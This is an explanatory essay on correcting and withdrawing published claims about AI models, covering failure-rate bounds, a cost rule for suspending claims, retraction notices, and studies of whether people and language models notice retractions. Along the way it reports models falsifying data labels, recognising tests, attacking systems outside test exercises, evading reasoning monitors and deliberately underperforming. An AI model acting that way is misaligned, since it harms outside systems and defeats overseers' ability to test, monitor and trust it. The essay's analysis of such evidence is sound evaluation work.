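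The trials also have to be independent, and Kwon's repeated runs on the same files were not. If the 300 requests were 30 requests sent ten times each, Alder might have only 30 independent trials, and zero failures would then give an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate.

How someone found the failure also matters. A hostile tester might spend a month looking for one request that gets through. That request disproves the claim "the safeguard never fails", but Alder can't count it as trial 301, since the tester picked it because it worked.

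One extra failure can make little difference to a rate. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, and a monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%). The older GPT-5.6 Sol got 73 flags on the same tasks. A 35th flag would raise Astra's rate to 0.065%, still less than half of Sol's.

The monitor flagged neither model at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a wider plan the model's developers didn't intend. Zero flags in 54,218 puts the rate of such actions below about one in 18,000 if the monitor misses nothing, or one in 9,000 if it misses half of all cases. Even one in 18,000 would allow some 550 cases in ten million tasks, so a company whose product handles that many can't claim from a very low rate that such actions don't happen.

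An upper bound on a failure rate covers only conditions similar to those of the test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm false labels would do, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. But at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates it measured were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend.

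The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises with no real systems within reach. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Those two runs disprove the claim that Astra never does this when told not to, at least in simulation. The claim that it does so less than 2% of the time still holds, because the upper bound on the rate is 1.3%. Astra might behave differently on real systems, because it often considered that the exercise might be simulated.

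Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caveat that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caveat made the conclusions less certain without changing any scores.

### Acting before anyone is sure

A published claim is often in doubt before anyone has confirmed a fault. Whoever published it then has to decide whether to leave it in place, and the decision should depend partly on how much harm would come from keeping a faulty claim or withdrawing a sound one.

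Let $q$ be the chance that the claim is false, $K$ the cost of keeping a false claim and $W$ the cost of withdrawing a true one. Keeping the claim has an expected cost of $qK$, and suspending it has an expected cost of $(1-q)W$. Suspension is cheaper when

$$qK > (1-q)W, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{W}{K+W}.$$

| Cost of keeping a false claim | Suspend if the chance it is false exceeds |
|---|---|
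| Equal to the cost of withdrawing a true one | 50% |
| 5 times as much | 17% |
| 20 times as much | 4.8% |
| 100 times as much | 1.0% |

The threshold of about 5% in the third row is unrelated to the 5% in the confidence bound. The confidence bound depends on how often a test would give a misleading result, while $q$ is someone's estimate of how likely the claim is to be false, given everything they know.

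Suppose Alder starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that its safeguard doesn't work as claimed. Then an outsider reports a failure, with some evidence. Alder thinks a report like this would turn up 80% of the time if the claim were false and 10% of the time if it were true. The chance that the claim is false rises to

$$q=\frac{0.02\times0.8}{0.02\times0.8+0.98\times0.1}\approx 14\%.$$

If keeping a false claim would do 20 times as much harm as withdrawing a true one, Alder should suspend the claim at once. If the same doubt arose over Heron 2's score of 82%, and the two mistakes would do about equal harm, Alder could leave the score up while it checked.

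The same rule applies to safety and capability claims, but it is stricter for most safety claims because errors in them do more harm. It can be just as strict for a capability claim. For example, customers who believe Heron 2 is good enough to maintain software unsupervised could lose a lot if it isn't.

### Objections to weighing the costs

Alder doesn't need exact figures for $K$ and $W$. With a 14% chance that the claim is false, suspension is the better choice if $K$ is more than about six times $W$. People can often agree that the ratio is above six even if they can't agree whether it is 20 or 50.

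A worse problem is that the company guesses $K$ itself and has a reason to guess too low. Withdrawing a true claim mostly hurts the company, which loses sales or delays a release, while a false claim may mainly hurt other people. The company should publish its estimates or let someone outside the company make them.

The rule also becomes unworkable if $K$ is enormous. If a false claim could do a million times as much harm as an unnecessary withdrawal, the company should suspend the claim at a one-in-a-million chance of error, and no safety claim about a complicated system is that certain. This is a reason not to let so much depend on one claim. If a second, independent safeguard would prevent 90% of the harm, $K$ falls from 20 times $W$ to twice $W$, and the threshold for suspending the claim rises from about 5% to 33%.

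The objection about false alarms is harder to answer. If a company suspends claims that are exactly at the 4.8% threshold, 20 out of 21 suspensions will turn out to be unnecessary, and people may stop paying attention. If only a share $r$ of readers act on a warning, the benefit of suspending a false claim shrinks to $rK$ and the threshold becomes $W/(rK+W)$. When half of readers ignore warnings and $K$ is 20 times $W$, the threshold is about 9%. Each false alarm may also reduce $r$ for the next warning, which is a further harm of withdrawing a true claim.

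This is a good reason to set a higher threshold for public alarms than for precautions inside a company. Pausing a test for a day frustrates only the engineers.

### Anthropic's isolation claims

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was evidence that other companies' test environments might not be sealed either. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found when it checked its own.

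Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which its Claude models may have reached the internet, and identified the incidents a day later. Stopping fits the cost rule well, because a short pause in testing does little harm compared with another intrusion.

Anthropic found six runs out of 141,006 in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the environments.

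The isolation claim is false, and it would have been false even if no model had attacked anything, because an open connection was enough to disprove it. A claim that such intrusions are rare still holds, since they occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six came from the same exercise, so they aren't independent, and the rate doesn't show how many runs had an open connection.

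Announcing three incidents also implied that the review had found no others. SecurityWeek reports that in August Anthropic found a batch of transcripts its first review had missed. One recorded an intrusion in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July post had dated the earliest incidents to April, so that date was wrong too.

Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecurityWeek reports only that it found no others of comparable or greater severity, so there may have been minor ones. A rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts would mean little unless all those transcripts gave a model internet access and a reason to attack something.

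Anthropic's account of the cause has also weakened. In July, it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, it had identified two alignment issues that recurred across the incidents, including biased reasoning.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate case that AISI reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured environment can't explain that case. Misconfiguration still contributed to Anthropic's own incidents, but the claim that it was the main cause should be stated with less confidence, at least until METR finishes the independent investigation that Anthropic has agreed to.

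The July post also reports that only the newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real. That was a single run, and even a model that stops only 5% of the time would sometimes do the same, so this is very weak evidence that newer models behave better. Anthropic was appropriately cautious and said more testing was needed.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

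OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI had assessed earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol as below Critical. It declined to say the same of Astra, but it did not claim that Astra had reached that level. In effect, it suspended the claim that its model was below Critical before anyone could show that the claim was false.

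Acting on the doubt disrupted OpenAI's work and required more computing. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the activity it covers. The company also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer, partly because of the unconfirmed finding about Astra and partly because of the Hugging Face incident.

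On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the suspended claim with a positive one, that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Astra scored perfectly on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

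This evidence easily refutes the claim that "Astra can't attack well-defended systems". It is a little weak as public proof of the first condition, which requires success against *many* systems, because the post describes expert assessments of two. OpenAI may have more evidence, or may think that Astra meets the second condition. An outside reader can reasonably want to see more before treating "Critical" as established. The evidence was more than enough for a company deciding how to guard the model.

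A model may also have crossed a threshold without being likely to cause a disaster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could therefore keep its claim of low risk, but it would need to suspend any claim that the models were still below the threshold, or make that claim much less certain.

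### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. The method works only if the text is a fair guide to what the model is doing. OpenAI had earlier reported that current models struggled to control their written reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring it.

In one set of tests, OpenAI asks models to follow harmless rules about how they write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among passages of similar length, Astra followed the rules about 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 2% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to, and calls for methods of checking models that go beyond their written reasoning.

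The earlier finding is out of date rather than wrong, but anyone who used it to argue that Astra's reasoning would always reveal misbehaviour should withdraw that argument. The narrower claim that reading the reasoning often helps detect misbehaviour is still sound, particularly if the monitor can also see the model's actions.

OpenAI now describes Astra's own alignment as the main layer of protection and monitoring as an additional one. Having several layers reduces the harm if any one claim is false. But the change also makes it more important that claims about alignment are true, and those claims depend on tests that Astra often recognises as tests.

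OpenAI also found that Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing. Astra did this on instruction, so the finding doesn't show that it tends to do so unprompted. Still, a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

One remaining claim shows how easily a report of no evidence can become a claim of inability. OpenAI reports that it has seen no evidence of Astra concealing its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. Elsewhere in the system card, it writes that its evaluations indicate Astra is not able to do so. If Astra were later found to do this, the claim of inability would be false, but it would still be true that OpenAI had seen no evidence of it as of September 2026.

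### When the danger is overstated

False warnings also do harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the extra checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. If Astra were less dangerous than OpenAI believes, the checks would be hindering defenders needlessly.

The same rule applies to warnings, but withdrawing a true warning often does more harm than keeping a false one. If it would do 20 times as much harm, the warning should stay until the chance that it is wrong reaches 20/21, or about 95%. That threshold is defensible for a precaution such as extra monitoring, but it is a poor standard for a statement of fact, because other people will use the statement as evidence when they write laws or decide what research to fund. OpenAI could keep its controls on Astra while conceding that its evidence for them had weakened.

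No balance of harms and benefits justifies keeping a report of something that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone "killed" its human operator for interfering with its mission. The story spread around the world. The Air Force denied running such a simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment.

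Hamilton's claim that a drone attacked its operator in a test needed a full retraction, and his correction amounted to one. He maintained that the outcome was plausible. That may be true, and other research on AI systems may support it, but his story is not evidence for it. Softening the claim to "a drone attacked its operator in an early simulation" would have been a mistake, because there was no simulation.

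Anthropic made a much smaller error in November 2025, in the post announcing its report on a cyber-espionage campaign. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic originally wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and noted the change on the page.

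A correction was the right remedy, because the main finding, that attackers had used Claude to do most of the work, didn't depend on the attack's speed. But the mistake was large, probably a factor of several hundred or more, and it exaggerated the danger. Anthropic had used the speed to argue that human hackers couldn't have kept up. Humans working by hand still couldn't, but ordinary hacking software can easily make several requests a second, so the corrected figure is little evidence that AI made the attack unusually fast.

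Security researchers also complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical details others would need to check its account. That is a reason to attribute the finding to Anthropic and hold it with less confidence, but not to retract the report, since nobody has shown the main finding to be false. The same would apply if a company reported that its model was safe but didn't publish the evidence.

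## How should a change be announced, and do readers take notice?

Anyone who changes a published claim should mark the change where readers will find the claim, and explain what changed and why. Even then, many readers keep relying on the old version, and so do most language models that researchers have tested.

### Three sets of figures in thirty hours

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026. It soon took the post down, then put it back later that afternoon with different test results. Forlini (2026) traced the changes for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* by comparing archived copies of the page with the version live the following evening.

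| Test | Model | First version | About 5:20 p.m. | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes up information. OpenAI halved Astra's rate, then restored the original figure.

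Other scores changed too. On OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Fortune that it might change this back, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. On a healthcare test, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. The higher of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which used the more powerful harness, rose from 98.6% in a draft that journalists received before the launch to 99.99% in the live post.

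OpenAI said that most test scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. It first blamed the post's removal on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and later said it had taken the post down for an unrelated reason that it couldn't disclose.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and that doing so helps its marketing. They also complained that Astra's system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious, saying that models, settings and graders are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. But he wants companies to report what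 changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

### Why a reader couldn't tell correction from selection

A company might change a score because it found a mistake, or because another run gave a result it liked better. Either way, readers see only that one number has replaced another.

Selection can mislead readers even if every run is genuine. Suppose a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ around a true average of $\mu$. If the company runs the test $k$ times and publishes the best result, the expected score is

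$$E[\text{best of } k] = \mu + c_k\sigma,$$

where $c_k$ is about 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten, if the scores follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs would be about 2.3 points too high on average. An outsider who checked that run would find nothing wrong with it.

The mathematics scores can change particularly easily. Claude Fable 5.1's three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of the 41 private problems in the repaired Tier 4. The four-problem difference between the highest and lowest scores could come from another run, a different setting or a different leaderboard. OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so it may not have rerun any tests.

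The direction of the changes doesn't settle the question. Lower mathematics scores for Fable and Sol made Astra look better, but higher healthcare scores for Anthropic's models didn't. The hallucination rates of Astra and Sol fell by similar amounts (2.2 and 2.8 points) and later rose again together. That looks more like a change in how OpenAI measured the rate than a lucky run for Astra, though this is a guess. OpenAI also discloses one kind of selection in the post, stating in a disclaimer that scores are the maximum at any effort level.

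In every version, Astra hallucinated less than Sol and led in mathematics, but other results changed. Astra's hallucination rate was 66% lower than Sol's in the first version, 79% lower at 5:20 p.m. and 66% lower again the next evening. The ranking of the other two models in mathematics changed each time, with Fable ahead of Sol, then behind it, then level. Someone choosing between those two could have drawn three different conclusions in just over a day, with no way to tell which was right.

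### What a notice should contain

A useful notice has six parts:

- the old claim, so that people who repeated it can recognise it
- the new claim, or a plain statement that nothing replaces it
- the reason, including any change in the model, settings, tasks or grader
- the date of the change
- who made the decision
- which conclusions no longer hold, and which still do

If Alder had to announce the leak in Heron 2's training data, the notice might read:

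> Correction, 3 June. On 12 May we wrote that Heron 2 repairs 82% of software faults. The correct figure is 76%. Heron 2's training data included 150 of the 500 test tasks, and our evaluation team decided to drop them after an outside researcher reported the leak. We withdraw the claim that Heron 2 is as good as a professional engineer, because we haven't compared them on the remaining tasks. We still claim that it repairs most faults of this kind.

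In its 2019 guidelines, COPE advises journals to publish retraction notices that identify the article and link to it, name whoever is retracting it and give the reasons. The notice should also appear promptly, be free to read and have a heading that distinguishes it from other kinds of correction. NISO's standard adds that the publisher should put "RETRACTED" in the article's title and pass its status on to databases, so that people who never see the notice are still warned.

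The sixth part is less necessary under those rules because a journal normally retracts a whole paper, but a company must include it when withdrawing one sentence of a system card.

Publishers often leave out part of the notice, such as the reason for the change or the name of the paper. IEEE usually gives no clear reason, and the journal that retracted Wang and Fan's study didn't give one either. MIT Sloan didn't name the ransomware paper in its note.

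It matters who decided on the change at a large company too. Forlini reports that different research teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and send them to a central team for publication. A correction by the team that ran the test is more reassuring than a change by whoever was editing the post.

A full notice would be excessive for a change from 57.7% to 57.9%. A dated line in a log at the bottom of the page would be enough. But if the change affects a ranking or a headline, the notice should be at the top, because few people scroll down to check whether a claim they have already read is still true.

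### Marking withdrawn claims with visible tags

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) shows how an author can announce changes throughout a long work. The book is a guide to training language models by grading their attempts at a task. In one chapter, Verma rechecks some of Verma's own earlier claims against a stricter rule about how many training runs a result needs. Each run starts from a different random seed, so a result from one seed may be luck.

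The three claims in that chapter's summary fared differently:

| Earlier claim | Result of the recheck |
|---|---|
| Progress on a school-mathematics benchmark levels off at training step 50 | Survived, because the effect is much larger than the noise |
| Storing a model's numbers in a compressed 4-bit format costs no quality | Retracted, because the evidence came from one seed |
| Retraining all of a model's weights makes it worse when it reasons before answering | Strengthened, with a difference of more than five standard errors in each comparison |

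Verma left the retracted claim in place and advises tagging it as having relied on one seed and failed the new rule, with a pointer to the explanation. Verma argues that silent edits would take away readers' reason to trust the remaining claims, because nobody could see that those claims had passed a test that others failed.

The book handles unresolved conflicts in a similar way. When two tests of the same search system gave accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, Verma printed both, named the test behind each and marked the disagreement as unsettled. OpenAI could have done the same with Astra's hallucination rates of 4.2% and 2% if it wasn't sure which figure was better.

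The explanation for a change should include the test settings, because they can reverse a result. One of Verma's trained models beat its untrained version by 16.7 points when neither reasoned before answering, but lost by 23.6 points when both did. Another of Verma's results couldn't be reproduced because a software library update had changed it. Keeping a record of the model version, software versions and exact scoring script for each run solves this problem and lets researchers explain a changed score in one sentence.

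The tags are one author's practice in one book, and nobody has tested whether readers notice them or change their minds because of them. Verma also chose which claims to recheck. But the practice takes almost no effort, and a company could copy it by striking through the old figure and printing the new one beside it.

### When a news story depends on the claim

News agencies routinely separate corrections from withdrawals. Reuters puts a note at the top of a corrected story explaining what it fixed, and the story stays in circulation. When a story is fundamentally wrong, the agency withdraws it and tells its clients whether a replacement will follow.

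A reporter whose story used a withdrawn score can apply the same distinction. If the story was mainly about the score, as with the headline "Astra cuts hallucinations by four-fifths", the reporter should withdraw or replace it, with a note either way. If the score was one detail in a story about Astra's launch, a correction is enough.

"OpenAI reported a rate of 2%" is still true as a record, but most readers took it as information about Astra, so the story needs a dated note with the current figure. TNW did something similar when it admitted publishing the mismatched comparison of Astra and Sol.

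Reporters can protect themselves by saving a copy of the page and noting the time. If the company later changes a figure, they can then show that they didn't misread it. For example, anyone who had written a story from the draft of OpenAI's post would have printed an ARC-AGI-3 score that differed from the published one.

### How far do people change their minds?

A good notice still has to persuade people. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis measured how much people change their beliefs after a retraction in a setting with no authors, politics or reputations. They recruited 1,212 participants online and paid them partly for the accuracy of their estimates.

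In the main version, a computer picks a "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and puts it in a box with four "noise balls", two of each colour. Participants see the colour of each ball drawn from the box, but not whether it is the truth ball or a noise ball. Each ball goes back in before the next draw. After each draw, participants estimate the chance that the truth ball is yellow. Sometimes, instead of a new draw, they get a retraction, which tells them that an earlier draw was a noise ball.

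If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow, and otherwise two are. Each yellow draw therefore multiplies the odds on yellow by 1.5 and each blue draw divides them by 1.5. After $y$ yellow and $b$ blue draws, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{yellow})}{P(\text{blue})} = 1.5^{\,y-b}.$$

Two yellow draws give odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance of yellow. If one turns out to be noise, only one draw counts and the chance falls to 60%. A new blue draw would also lower it to 60%, so participants should respond to the retraction and the blue draw the same way.

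On average, participants changed their estimates about 50% less after a retraction than after an equivalent new draw. Someone who responded perfectly to new draws but only half as much to retractions would stop at an estimate of about 65%.

Gonçalves and colleagues think this is because retractions are harder to process. A blue ball is evidence by itself, but to use the message "that ball was noise", you have to remember the ball's colour and work out what you would have believed without it. Participants took longer over retractions, and their answers were less accurate and more variable. They did better when the retracted draw was the most recent one, probably because they could return to their previous estimate. The effect also appeared when people gave only one estimate at the end of each round, so reluctance to abandon an earlier answer can't fully explain it.

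This suggests two ways to improve notices, though the experiment tested neither. One is to publish them quickly, before readers base other beliefs on the faulty claim. The other is to state the corrected result, so that readers don't have to work it out themselves. For example, "Heron 2 repairs 76% of faults" is easier to use than "disregard 150 of the tasks behind our earlier figure".

Real readers may well do worse than people looking at coloured balls, because they forget what they read, may distrust whoever issued the notice, and sometimes want the old claim to be true. Earlier psychological experiments with stories, advertisements and scientific findings also found that corrections don't fully undo the effect of the original claim. But a notice that works only partly is still worth publishing, because the finding that corrections backfire and strengthen the original belief has mostly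 failed to replicate, according to Gonçalves and colleagues.

### Retracted papers stay in use

Many people never see the notice. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a public index of research, listed 397 of them, and other authors had cited 212 of those (53%) a year or more after the retraction.

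The average of 5.6 late citations per paper overstates the problem, because one paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations and the median was one. Some authors may have cited a paper to discuss its retraction. Gracia tried to check this but couldn't confirm enough of the citations to meet a standard set in advance. In the 24 confirmed citations, nobody mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. These 24 are examples and don't give a reliable rate.

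OpenAlex had flagged 392 of the 397 papers as retracted, so a lack of labels didn't cause the late citations, at least in this index. Researchers who cited the papers probably never checked OpenAlex, or had saved a copy years before.

Wikipedia's editors are often slow to react too. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition:

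| When an editor added the citation | Share |
|---|---|
| Before the retraction | 51.5% |
| After the retraction, without a warning in the text | 20.1% |
| After the retraction, with a warning in the text | 28.4% |

The first two groups needed correction, and a citation in them typically stayed uncorrected for 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if it was removed or the main text carried a warning. They didn't count a flag in the reference list, so readers who check the references were somewhat better served than these figures indicate.

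Wikipedia editors fixed citations of retracted papers sooner if the program RetractionBot had flagged them or if the papers were free to read. They were slower to fix citations of highly cited papers, perhaps because those papers looked more authoritative. These are correlations, so the bot may not explain the whole difference, but they fit the obvious explanation that people fix errors that are pointed out to them. The delay for highly cited papers is worrying for AI research, where the claims that most need correcting are often famous.

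If the publisher edits an article silently, there is nothing for a bot to flag. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, collected 500 articles and conference papers that appeared to contain text from a chatbot, often because the authors had left in phrases such as "as of my last knowledge update". Journals had changed only 15 of them:

| Kind of change | Articles |
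|---|---|
| Full retraction | 6 |
| Formal correction | 5 |
| Silent edit | 5 |

The total is 16 because one article had a silent edit and then a formal correction. A third of the changed articles had silent edits. The real share may be higher, since people can detect a silent edit only if somebody kept the earlier version.

Formal notices took a median of 104 days, and they didn't always fix the problem. Glynn found that only one of the five corrections brought the article into line with the publisher's own rules on declaring AI use. In another case, the journal disclosed the AI use in a separate erratum but left the chatbot's words in the article. This dataset covers how authors wrote their papers, not whether their claims were right, so it can't show how often publishers silently change scores or conclusions.

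### Do language models recognise retracted work?

People increasingly ask language models about research instead of reading it, so it matters whether the models have learned about retractions. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of 145 of these, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

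For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues chose 217 studies that had attracted a lot of attention online, most of them retracted. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of each study 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. It answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

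That was a small model from 2024, and journals had retracted some of the papers after its training ended. Asking about quality was also an indirect test. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three other models directly about 161 well-known articles, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

| Model | Retracted articles it recognised |
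|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

All three models missed the same 125 retracted articles. When a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. The models wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers about articles still in good standing. A reported retraction is therefore worth taking seriously, but the absence of a report is very weak evidence that an article still stands. These models had no internet access, and one that can search for a retraction notice may do much better.

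When a notice is missing, models also can't identify a flawed article by assessing it themselves. Thelwall asked three models whether published articles had clear errors in their methods, and each reported errors in most of them, so their answers couldn't distinguish the bad papers from the rest.

Labels seem to make it much easier for models to recognise retracted articles. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When given the full text, the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. The sample is tiny, but the result supports NISO's advice to put the label in the title.

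Gracia has better evidence from errors in European Union laws that officials later corrected. Five models saw the original and corrected versions of 59 passages side by side and had to choose the one that applies:

| What the models saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53% |
| The passages and the name of the law | 53% |
| The passages with dates, and one labelled as a correction | 93% |

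Without labels, the models did about as well as chance. With them, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time and the smallest 65%. But the labels nearly gave away the answer, and labels in training data might not work as well as labels in a question. Gracia also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of a company that develops tools for such measurements. He used an AI model for nearly all the checking, and some of that checking failed its own quality controls. Still, the gap between 53% without labels and 93% with them is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily, because scoring a choice between two passages takes little judgement.

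Developers of AI research tools could test for this directly. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes scoring a system by

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\text{all citations that support a claim}}.$$

If a system supports its claims with 50 citations and two are to retracted papers with no warning, it scores 0.96. Chauhan admits that most systems would score nearly 1 on ordinary questions because retractions are rare, so the score is useful mainly in fields with many retracted papers. Stem-cell research is one such field, and Chauhan cites research in which three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

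### Should this affect the choice of remedy?

If readers respond to a correction only half as much as they should, Alder may be tempted to choose a stronger remedy than the fault deserves. It could retract the 82% entirely, hoping that readers' partial response would leave them near the truth.

Exaggerating a retraction would be a mistake. The 50% is an average from an experiment with coloured balls, so nobody knows how far a particular audience would move. Readers who believed the retraction would discard a sound result of 76%, and once people learned that companies exaggerate their retractions, they would discount later ones. It makes more sense to choose the remedy that fits the evidence and put the extra effort into making sure people see it.

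Retractions have one practical advantage over downgrades, which is that "RETRACTED" fits in a title, and OpenAlex, RetractionBot and Chauhan's score all depend on that status. A downgrade has no such label, so Chauhan's formula would still give a perfect score to a system that repeated Heron 2's old score of 82%. When authors downgrade a claim, they should change the title, headline or summary where it appears, and issue a formal correction if they can, so that databases have something to record.

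None of these studies tested how people respond to a downgraded claim. The nearest evidence comes from corrections, and it isn't encouraging. Gracia found that a public dataset of EU law still had the uncorrected wording for 95.5% of the corrections that could be checked. Thelwall and colleagues gave ChatGPT some articles that had corrections or expressions of concern, and ChatGPT didn't mention these notices.

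A downgrade could work better than a retraction because it gives people something to believe in place of the old claim. But "weaker than we said" is harder to grasp than "wrong" and easier to ignore, so a downgrade could also work worse.

A small change to the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues could test whether downgrades have the same weakness as retractions. After two yellow draws, one group would learn that one of the balls came from a box with eight noise balls instead of four. That draw is still evidence for yellow, but it multiplies the odds of yellow by only 1.25, so the correct estimate falls from 69% to 65%. Another group would instead see a new blue ball from a box with ten noise balls, which should lower the estimate by the same amount. Downgrades would share the weakness if the first group lowered its estimate less than the second.
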